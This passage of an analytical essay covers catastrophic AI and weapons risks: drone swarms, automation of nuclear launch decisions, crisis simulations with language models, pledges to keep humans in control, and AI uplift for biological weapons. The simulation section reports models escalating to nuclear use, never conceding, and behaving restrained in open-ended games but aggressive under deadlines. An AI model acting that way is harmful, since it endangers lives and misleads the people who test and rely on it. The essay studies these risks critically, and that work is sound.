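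The point about discrimination is the essay's best contribution. Progress in military AI is a poor guide to the danger, because an army may still be years from trusting a drone to choose targets among its own troops when a less scrupulous user would already find the drone good enough. The point also explains why the first and fourth premises don't have to be true together, since most states don't want to buy a weapon that can't distinguish its targets from other people.

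Some readers who commented on the essay thought it underestimated the difficulty of the software, which would need long testing that would be hard to do in secret. Others asked why anyone wanting to kill civilians at random would choose drones, when bombs, sieges and attacks on essential services are simpler. Another objection was that international law already forbids using conventional weapons in this way. The reply was that drones could threaten many more people than the same weight of ordinary munitions, and that once large militaries mass-produced them, smaller buyers would get them too.

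The objection that simpler methods exist is persuasive for governments with air forces, which have killed civilians with bombs for a century. It is weaker for a government without an air force, or for a ruler who wants to kill some of a city's people and keep the city. But that ruler needs a swarm that can choose whom to kill, and the essay's claim about existing technology covers only indiscriminate swarms, which seem closest to feasible but also have the most substitutes.

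Russell made a similar claim about feasibility in 2017, when he guessed that a crash programme would take less than two years. No state is known to have built a swarm for mass killing in the nine years since. Three years after Russell's guess, a critic of Aguirre noted the absence of any public project, in a discussion headed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, and took it as a sign that such drones were "not so easy or useful". Limited usefulness now looks like a better explanation than difficulty. States have since built small drones by the million and, if Ukraine's account of the V2U is true, have fielded at least one type that can pick its own targets. They have chosen to use these drones against soldiers, vehicles and infrastructure, and in Kherson against civilians a few at a time.

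### Terrorists and other armed groups

Non-state groups were quick to adopt drones. According to Kallenborn, the Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul. In December 2018, reports of drones near Gatwick airport grounded flights for about 30 hours, and nobody has established who was responsible. Kallenborn knew of no group that had developed a true swarm.

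The most cited mass attack by such a group took place in January 2018, when homemade drones attacked Russian forces in Syria. The conflicting accounts of it show how little anyone can learn from a single case. Kallenborn put the number of drones at 13 in his study and at ten in a later article, while Turchin put it at 31. Russia said it had stopped them all without injuries. A group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed an air-defence launcher worth $400 million, but Kallenborn found no independent confirmation of this.

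Even the highest of these numbers is far below the point where autonomy becomes necessary. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones. President Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot and that the operation took more than a year and a half to prepare. If a wartime state with a large drone industry needed that long for 117 drones, an isolated terrorist group is very unlikely to be able to assemble 100,000 in secret. Maas and colleagues also doubt that a non-state group could prepare a near-global attack without someone noticing.

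A small attack could still be terrible, but terrorists have other ways to carry one out, as Scharre noted when he compared drones to the cars that attackers drive into crowds. In Nice in 2016, one man with a truck killed 86 people. Drones might appeal more to someone who wanted to kill a particular, well-guarded person, but that is a problem for bodyguards and police and doesn't involve mass destruction.

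The danger would be much greater if a group could obtain weapons that a state had built. Iran has supplied drones to groups such as Hezbollah and Yemen's Houthis, which also have territory, money and engineers. But an enemy can retaliate against these groups' leaders and property, which gives them a reason for restraint that a small cell lacks. Hackers might take over a state's swarm without buying or moving any weapons. In all these cases, the number of autonomous weapons a terrorist could use would depend mainly on how many of them governments had built and how well they guarded them.

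## Autonomy in the control and delivery of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons could kill far more people than a drone swarm. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

Nuclear command and control, the system through which states order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons, has to meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must always be ready to fire when leaders order it, and they must never fire otherwise. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that meeting both demands is effectively impossible. Automation often helps with one at the expense of the other.

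### The steps from warning to delivery

Warning comes from satellites that detect the heat of a rocket launch and from radars that track incoming objects. Computers have processed these signals for decades. More automation at this step is fairly uncontroversial, since better software could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks.

Officers then assess whether the signal means an attack. Software that did this alone would have to recognise a surprise nuclear attack, which has never happened. Horowitz and colleagues point out that there are no data on what precedes such an attack, so a machine-learning system could at best report that something was unusual. A country preparing to strike first can also look much like one that fears an attack and is preparing to respond.

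The leader also needs advice about what the enemy intends and how to respond. The KGB tried to automate part of this advice with a computer program called VRYAN, which compared American and Soviet power. It was meant to warn Soviet leaders when only a pre-emptive strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. But intelligence officers tended to submit data that fitted what the leaders already believed, so the program reinforced their fears. This contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Moscow allegedly put forces on higher readiness because it suspected that a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a real attack.

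In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast can take less than 15, so the president may have only a few minutes to decide. Full autonomy at this step would mean that software authorises a launch once certain conditions are met. No state is known to have given software this power, according to Maas and colleagues.

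Machines are better suited to transmitting a launch order than to deciding whether to give one, because by then the leader has already made the decision. An American system that came online in 1968 could, once someone had activated it, keep sending a launch order even if an attack destroyed the command centres. But automation can remove chances to catch a mistake. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, but each could reportedly retarget its whole arsenal in ten seconds. Russian missiles would reportedly switch back to their wartime targets automatically if someone launched them without a flight plan.

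Ballistic missiles steer themselves after launch, so delivery has long been partly automatic. An uncrewed bomber would be a bigger change because it could patrol with a nuclear weapon before anyone had decided to use it. It could also stay up longer than a crew can. By 2019 the longest mission by B-2 bomber pilots was about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80. But with no crew aboard, nobody could take physical control of the weapon if the aircraft malfunctioned or a hacker took it over. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, and Iran kept it. US Air Force generals have said they want crews on nuclear bombers, while a Russian general suggested in 2012 that Russia could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

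### Why most alarms would be false

Automatic launch is dangerous mainly because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that:

- the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million;
- the warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks;
- it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days.

Over a million days, the system would on average face one real attack, which it would almost certainly detect, and raise 100 false alarms. About 99 of every 100 alarms would therefore be false, even though the system is right on 9,999 days out of 10,000. If each alarm launched the missiles automatically, the country would start a nuclear war by mistake about every 27 years.

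At least half of the alarms would be real only if false alarms came no more than once in a million days, or about every 2,700 years. No country could confirm such a low rate by watching its system work. Ten years without a false alarm would give 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about one in 1,200 days.

Adding a second kind of sensor greatly reduces false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's. If satellites and radars each raised a false alarm once in 10,000 days, both would do so on the same day only once in 100 million days. But if one in a hundred of the satellites' false alarms came with a false radar alarm, both would raise false alarms together once in a million days. If real attacks were equally rare, about half of the alarms raised by both systems would be false. A software bug, a cyberattack or a badly run exercise could affect both systems at once.

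The assumed rate of false alarms is not especially pessimistic by Cold War standards. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live screens at American command centres and looked like a large Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles. People recognised both alarms as false.

### What Petrov added

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when the new Oko satellite system reported, with its highest confidence rating, that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, and the usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

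Petrov later described "a funny feeling in my gut" and said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. That is far higher than the 1 percent in the example, which assumes an ordinary day. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, and relations with Washington were terrible. If the daily chance of an attack had risen to one in 10,000, an alarm from the same warning system would have been right about half the time.

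Petrov also used evidence that the alarm did not take into account. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. Suppose that false alarms always show a handful of missiles, but only one real attack in 50 would begin that way. If a real attack and a false alarm had seemed equally likely beforehand, the small number of missiles would lower the chance of a real attack from 50 percent to about 2 percent. Engineers could have programmed the computer to make that calculation only if they had thought of it beforehand, which is why human judgment is most valuable in situations that the designers did not foresee.

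Petrov may not have prevented a war single-handedly, since he had no authority to launch anything and the officers and politicians above him might also have doubted the report. His decision was also risky, because dismissing a real attack would have left his country less time to respond. But a country whose missiles can survive an attack loses much less by waiting than by responding to a false alarm.

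### How deference removes the safeguard

A person protects against false alarms only if they sometimes overrule the machine. In the illustrative example, an officer who caught nine out of ten false alarms would increase the average time between mistaken launches from 27 years to about 270, while one who caught only one in a hundred would add about three months.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment, makes the second kind of officer a real possibility. In flight simulator experiments, people with a very good but imperfect automated system missed problems it failed to point out. They also followed it when their training suggested this would endanger the plane. The American Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had the final say over firing but trusted their radar systems' mistaken identifications. Army investigators found a culture of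 "trusting the system without question".

A warning system's good record in peacetime can make this worse. Officers who have seen it work correctly on thousands of ordinary days may come to trust it, although none of those days tested it in a nuclear crisis. During a crisis, they may also have only minutes to find a reason to disagree with its assessment.

Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the wording of an alert matters. Oko had measured a flash of light, but the screen displayed "missile strike", which was an interpretation. If it had displayed only a flash, Petrov would have needed more time to work out what it meant, but he would have known how little the system had detected. Training also helps if officers practise with false alarms and their superiors don't punish them for doubting the system.

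### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision to launch, with a system called Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand". Its purpose was to make sure that Soviet missiles would retaliate even if an American attack killed the country's leaders. Horowitz and colleagues, who relied partly on interviews with former Soviet officers, describe it as working roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, someone switched the system on.
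2. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors watched for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the military's General Staff.
4. If no order to halt came within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system gave launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Those officers could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

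On this account, a person still made the final decision. But the duty officers would have been in a far worse position than Petrov, because they would have known that a bomb had gone off and that contact with Moscow had been lost, and they would have had nobody to consult. The designers evidently expected them to launch.

Former officials disagree about whether the Soviet Union put the system into operation. Some said that it studied or perhaps developed a dead hand but never activated it, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. Several others said Perimeter was active, but their accounts don't make clear how automated it was. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Russia has not explained what people do in the current version, so it is unsafe to assume either that the system is fully automatic or that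 officers still staff the bunker.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the Americans, which seems to defeat the purpose of a deterrent. The former officers say it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. A leader who trusted Perimeter to retaliate could wait to see whether any bombs arrived, instead of having to act on an uncertain warning for fear of losing the ability to strike back.

This argument is serious because sensors that detect nuclear explosions should raise far fewer false alarms than satellites that detect launches. Sunlight reflected off clouds can trigger a false launch warning, but it can't shake the ground or release radiation. The greatest danger would come from a single explosion, perhaps an accident or a terrorist attack, that coincided with a communications failure while the system was on. An American strike on Soviet command centres could also have met the conditions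 for launching everything, even if Washington had meant the strike to be limited. American planners couldn't allow for that if they did not know that Perimeter existed.

### The case for an American dead hand

In 2019 the American defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States might need its own "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop Again*, 2025). They argued that hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between warning and attack, perhaps so much that a president could not respond before the missiles hit. An enemy might then hope to escape retaliation by destroying the American command system in a first strike.

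Schwartz and Horowitz describe further optimists' arguments. AI could make early warning more accurate and reduce the chance of missing a real attack, which would make a first strike less tempting. Their own survey experiments suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, because people have less control over whether it is carried out.

The best reply to Lowther and McGiffin is that a country with missile submarines at sea doesn't have to launch within minutes. Even if a first strike destroyed every American missile silo and bomber base, the surviving submarines could retaliate hours or days later. Automation would be more useful if an enemy could find the submarines, but Horowitz and colleagues explain that this is very hard because small underwater drones have short-range sensors, limited batteries and slow communications. An attacker would have to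 find every submarine, track each one until a weapon arrived, and destroy them all at nearly the same time, because a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

Submarine crews still need an order to fire, so submarines do not fully solve the problem of an attack that kills the leaders who would give it. But a government can prepare for that without AI. Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, to be opened only if an attack destroys the government. The letters let commanders carry out the prime minister's decision after the prime minister is dead, but a human commander must still judge whether the government has been destroyed.

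An automated threat is also difficult to demonstrate. Horowitz and colleagues compare it to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it. Handing control to software is more like removing the wheel without being able to throw it out. The enemy may not believe that control has been handed over, and then both sides face the danger without any gain in deterrence.

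Horowitz and colleagues predict that the countries most likely to automate will be those that most fear losing their ability to retaliate. The United States is therefore an unlikely candidate, and Maas and colleagues report that senior American defence officials have rejected the idea. Research cited by Horowitz and colleagues found that Chinese officials have worried more about missing a real attack than about false alarms. China's growing arsenal could ease that fear, because more warheads make it more likely that some would survive an attack. Tang (2026) reports in *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* that the Pentagon counted warheads in the low 600s through 2024 and expected more than 1,000 by 2030. But the Pentagon also expected China to keep many of its weapons at higher readiness by 2030, which would give China less time to check a warning.

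### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. President Vladimir Putin confirmed the project in March 2018 and presented it as a response to American missile defences. In October 2025 he said that Russia had launched one from a submarine and run its reactor for the first time. A few days later Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine designed to carry the torpedo. These events suggest that the weapon is well past the design stage, but a first test under nuclear power does not mean it is ready for regular service.

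Poseidon is not an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense if a person chooses the city or fleet it will attack, though people often call it autonomous because it travels so far without a crew. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that it could choose its own target. A Russian source had suggested that it might use AI to evade enemy ships, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expected it to follow a simple, fairly direct route because that would be more reliable.

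The greater problem is how long Poseidon would take to reach its target. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea. A ballistic missile arrives in about half an hour and cannot be recalled after launch. Poseidon's journey is long enough that two governments could agree to a ceasefire while the weapon was still a day from its target.

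Russia could avoid this by giving the torpedo a way to receive a recall order, but radio works badly under water. A recall system could also fail, and an enemy might try to hack it or fake a recall order. Without one, Poseidon would continue its attack even if the Russian government no longer wanted it to. A person would have chosen the target but could not stop the attack from going ahead two days later.

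Poseidon could in theory make Russia feel safer and so less tempted to automate anything else. Horowitz and colleagues expect this benefit to be small, because a torpedo can't reach inland command centres or missile fields.

### Six routes to escalation

AI can raise the risk of nuclear war even if nobody gives it control of a nuclear weapon. Maas and colleagues describe six routes by which this could happen:

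1. A state gives AI part of the nuclear decision, such as authorising a launch or drawing up lists of targets that nobody checks.
2. AI speeds up a conflict, or leaders believe that it will, and they make a rushed decision.
3. AI fails in a system that nuclear forces depend on but that isn't part of nuclear command, such as the electrical grid or the vehicles that carry warheads.
4. AI-generated falsehoods make it harder for leaders to know what is happening. An invented example would be a convincing recording of a president ordering an attack.
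5. Attackers use AI to break into nuclear command networks. A government might also mistake an intrusion into a conventional system for preparation for a nuclear strike, especially if the two kinds of forces share equipment.
6. Military AI in other areas makes a state fear for its nuclear forces, for example because drones seem to be following its submarines.

These routes can lead to four kinds of escalation. In intentional escalation, a state knowingly escalates because it expects to gain. For example, a government might strike first if it thought it had found all of its enemy's submarines. Inadvertent escalation results from wrong information, and accidental escalation happens without any properly informed decision to launch. Catalytic escalation begins with a third party, such as a group that hacks one country's warning system to make that country attack another.

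Only the first route requires a state to automate the nuclear decision. A rule that a person must order every launch would block much of that route but leave the other five open. For example, a president deceived by a false recording could still order a launch. These routes are hypothetical, and there is no good way to estimate their probabilities. Some of them also depend more on what leaders believe than on what AI can do. A government might put its missiles on alert because it thought drones could track submarines reliably, even if they could not. A flash war between conventional forces could also prompt such an alert.

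### Language models in simulated crises

AI could also influence a nuclear decision through the advice it gives, and researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five models run eight imaginary countries through 14 simulated days. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

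In the most detailed later study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. An accident sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model was told about the accident.

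At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be anything from a threat to an attack, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Models reached it three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents after choosing less extreme nuclear actions. This distinction would matter little in a real crisis, because a leader who comes close to all-out war leaves little room for accidents.

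GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four that it played against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Its opponents had sometimes taken its earlier restraint as a sign that it would not attack. A military could make the same mistake if it tested a model under calm conditions and then relied on it in a crisis.

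The rules of the game probably encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action on a turn generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. No real people would die, and a model could still win after using nuclear weapons. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Models may also be more aggressive when they can tell that a crisis is not real, as the video game result in the Vals AI tests suggests.

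Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. No people played the same games, which makes it hard to judge how unusual the models' choices were. But he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

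The 95 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI would recommend nuclear weapons to a real president. The change under deadlines is more useful evidence, because it shows that a model that is restrained in one setting may not be restrained in another. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His results matter more for AI advisers, since one that never suggests a concession could narrow a leader's choices without controlling any weapon.

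### Promises to keep people in control

Governments have made several promises about AI and nuclear weapons, which differ in how much of the process they cover. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to warning and advice. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year.

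On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's official summary included the same point. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) described the statement as the first of its kind between the two countries, but it was unclear whether any talks would follow. The statement covered only the decision, so a president would arguably comply with it even if he had three minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation and no independent way to check it.

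In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications that called for keeping these systems under human control. The resolution does not bind governments, and the United States and Russia voted against it. A state can oppose the resolution and still keep people in control, as the United States says it does. However, the vote suggests that the largest nuclear powers did not want the General Assembly to set the rules.

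President Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with "SI", or superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The agreement he described is broader than the Lima statement because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons. But it is vaguer, since Bessent did not define a major military action or say how much a person would have to do to be "involved".

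The evidence for the agreement is also weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi had told Trump that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's proposal is compatible with Bessent's account, but it concerns AI in general and does not confirm an agreement on military decisions.

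Trump, Xi and Putin affirmed in writing that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. This was a notable step for China, which had resisted joining nuclear arms control talks with the United States and Russia. The agreement also included Russia, which took no part in the Lima statement and probably still has Perimeter. The dialogue could cover automated launch systems, but the leaders did not promise that it would.

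Governments have given up little by making these promises so far, because few of them seem to want automatic launch. The promises would be harder to keep if a government came to believe that an enemy could destroy its missiles before it could respond. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. For nuclear weapons, such limits would have to cover how leaders check a warning and how much time they have to do it, as well as who gives the final order.

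## Chemical and biological weapons: autonomous delivery and AI help in making them

AI could help both to make and to deliver chemical and biological weapons, but it would usually help different people with each. A government that already has a chemical weapon might want an autonomous drone to carry it, but wouldn't need a chatbot's advice. Someone without a weapon might ask a chatbot for help making one, and would have no use for the drone until the weapon was made.

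### Swarms as a means of delivery

Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation specialist at the Middlebury Institute, studied delivery in *Swarming Destruction* (2018). *Drones of Mass Destruction*, their summary of it in War on the Rocks, concludes that drone swarms could help both attackers and defenders, but strongly favour the attacker where chemical and biological weapons are concerned.

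Chemical and biological weapons have often disappointed armies because weather makes them unreliable and protective clothing can defeat them. Drones that share information could adapt to changing conditions, and a swarm could combine chemical and conventional weapons more closely than armies can now. But a defender could mislead the swarm by feeding it false information.

Swarms could also help prevent an attack or limit its effects. They could search for hidden weapons facilities and smuggled material, map a contaminated area for rescuers, and help clean it up. Drones with different types of sensor could check one another's readings. Kallenborn and Bleek expect these uses to matter less, because attacks are rare and it is uncertain whether anyone can build reliable detectors for drones to carry.

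They also worry that greater accuracy would weaken the moral case against these weapons. In 1968 nerve agent drifted from an American test site in Utah and killed thousands of sheep. The public reaction contributed to a review that ended the US biological weapons programme, and a weapon that never drifted might have caused less outrage.

However, indiscriminate harm is not the only reason people object to chemical weapons. In 2018, after attackers used a nerve agent against one former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. The case is an imperfect test because the agent later killed a bystander, but most expulsions came before her death.

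Kallenborn and Bleek's case for swarms also depends more on the drones communicating with each other than on their choosing targets autonomously. A person could select every target and still get much of the benefit of a swarm.

### Riot-control agents in Ukraine

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban, reported in November 2024 that samples from a trench in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region contained a riot-control agent, the type of irritant that police use as tear gas. In February 2025 it reported the same finding for samples from further incidents in Ukraine. Ukraine said that drones had dropped the munitions.

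Ukraine collected the samples, and the OPCW checked how they had been handled before its designated laboratories analysed them. The reports are therefore strong evidence that the irritant was present, but they do not assign responsibility. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

These findings do not show that the drones were autonomous, and most small drones in the war have pilots. The incidents suggest that cheap drones have made irritants easier to use in trench warfare, but they provide no evidence about what autonomy would add.

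### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons comes from an experiment in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without the usual safety filters.

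For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without the models and 40 percent with them. At the internet group's actual rate, a trial of this size had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds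 of success.

Other results suggest modest help. In a cell-growing task, 69 percent of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. More of the language-model group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

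A real attacker would need to get a working laboratory and the materials, which the researchers provided, and to combine the separate tasks into one project, which no participant had to do. But a real attacker could also work for much longer than eight weeks. The success rates are therefore a poor estimate of anyone's chance of making a weapon, and the comparison between the groups is more useful.

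### Lack of skill or bad advice?

The usual explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the know-how people get only from practice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation because a video can show how an expert works. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, similarly says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

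In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) point to another cause: the models often gave wrong advice. They studied the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one task, in which participants had to choose materials at a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) completed the task, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

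But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the hands-on stage to as much as 41 percent. Those 29 may have been the most capable participants, so the others might have done worse even with correct advice. Still, the reanalysis is good evidence that the trial partly measured fixable mistakes made by mid-2025 models.

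Novices also had trouble using the models well. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices using language models scored 28 percent, while the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent, according to the Hindustan Times. The novices used older models, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that even an older leading model scored 43.8 percent alone. Human virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. Novices may reject good answers because they can't tell them from bad ones, or they may fail to ask the right questions.

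In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience is a poor safeguard because the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They draw on the roughly 60 years of experience that they and their colleagues have between them, although experts can easily forget how hard basic skills are for a beginner. The trial is some evidence against their claim, since 94 percent of the participants did not complete the core tasks, but it is weak evidence about what a determined person could learn in a year or two.

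### Newer models and the developers' own tests

No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published, and such trials will probably always lag behind the technology. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four new leading models came out while it was running. The co-author would like a new trial about every six months.

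Rodriguez and colleagues write that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, so a new trial might well find more uplift. Planning studies, which involve no laboratory work, already find more. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, including two from 2024 that found no significant uplift. A later study reported scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4, and a 2026 study of 57 novices found that language models made their answers 4.16 times as accurate. The studies used different tasks and participants, so these numbers don't measure a rate of progress, but they suggest that AI now helps more with computer work than with laboratory work.

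The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the newest trial, which was very small. The developer gave novices five hours to write a plan using either its new Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model that anyone can download. The trial involved no laboratory work and its results were not statistically significant, so it provides little evidence about either model.

The developer wanted to know the marginal risk, meaning how much danger Beam would add to what was already available. That question is reasonable for one release, but if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

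Developers also set thresholds for when a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another for help with novel ones. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework made a similar distinction. The distinction matters because a novice could do great harm by copying a known weapon, while a novel one would probably require experts, but existing medicines and detectors might not work against it. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make such weapons.

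Anthropic applies the distinction in its 2026 system cards, the documents that report its tests of new models. In a planning trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. None of the plans was fully viable. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

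These are Anthropic's own judgments, and it chose the thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests, and sells the models. Outsiders can't check all of its evidence, partly because publishing it in full could be dangerous. Still, the planning trial suggests that experts benefit too, which the trial with novices could not have shown.

### Five obstacles to making and using a weapon

Making a weapon involves several obstacles, and AI does not lower them equally.

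| Obstacle | What AI or autonomy could ease | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Finding, combining and explaining published research | Ensure that a novice recognises a wrong answer |
| Materials | Explaining what a project needs | Supply restricted materials or make a suspicious seller cooperate |
| Skill | Helping to find mistakes, and perhaps running some work on laboratory robots | Give a person the skill that comes from practice |
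| Testing | Predicting some results on a computer | Prove that a weapon works without a real test |
| Delivery | Flying and coordinating drones | Control the weather or stop people from protecting themselves |

Making a chemical weapon also takes much more than knowledge. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers got a drug-discovery model to list tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules within hours. Someone would still have had to make the molecules, and nobody had shown that most would work. The same review found no published case of researchers making and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI.

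The best time to stop an attacker may be when they order materials, because suppliers can check orders and customers no matter what advice the customer has received. AI could weaken these checks by designing things they don't recognise. Laboratory robots could reduce the need for skill, but they are expensive, and a company that rents them out can ask its customers what they are doing.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard chemical and biological weapons can be to make and use. It had trained scientists and a lot of money, but its nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than it could have. Its attempts at biological weapons apparently harmed nobody. An AI that found mistakes might have helped Aum much more than it would help a person working alone, because the cult already had the people and facilities to act on the advice.

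Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish a person working alone, who mainly gains information from AI, from an organised group, which can turn that information into something practical. Insiders at a laboratory may already have the skill and access they need. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. Governments gain relatively little because they already employ experts, but even a small improvement to a large state programme could be important.

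A large uplift at one stage can leave the overall chance of success low. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-five chance of overcoming each of the five obstacles. The chance of overcoming all of them is one in 3,125. If AI removed the knowledge obstacle, the chance would rise fivefold, but only to one in 625.

The number of attempts matters too. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from about 3 percent to 15 percent. These numbers are invented, and real obstacles are not independent, since a group good at overcoming one is probably good at overcoming others.

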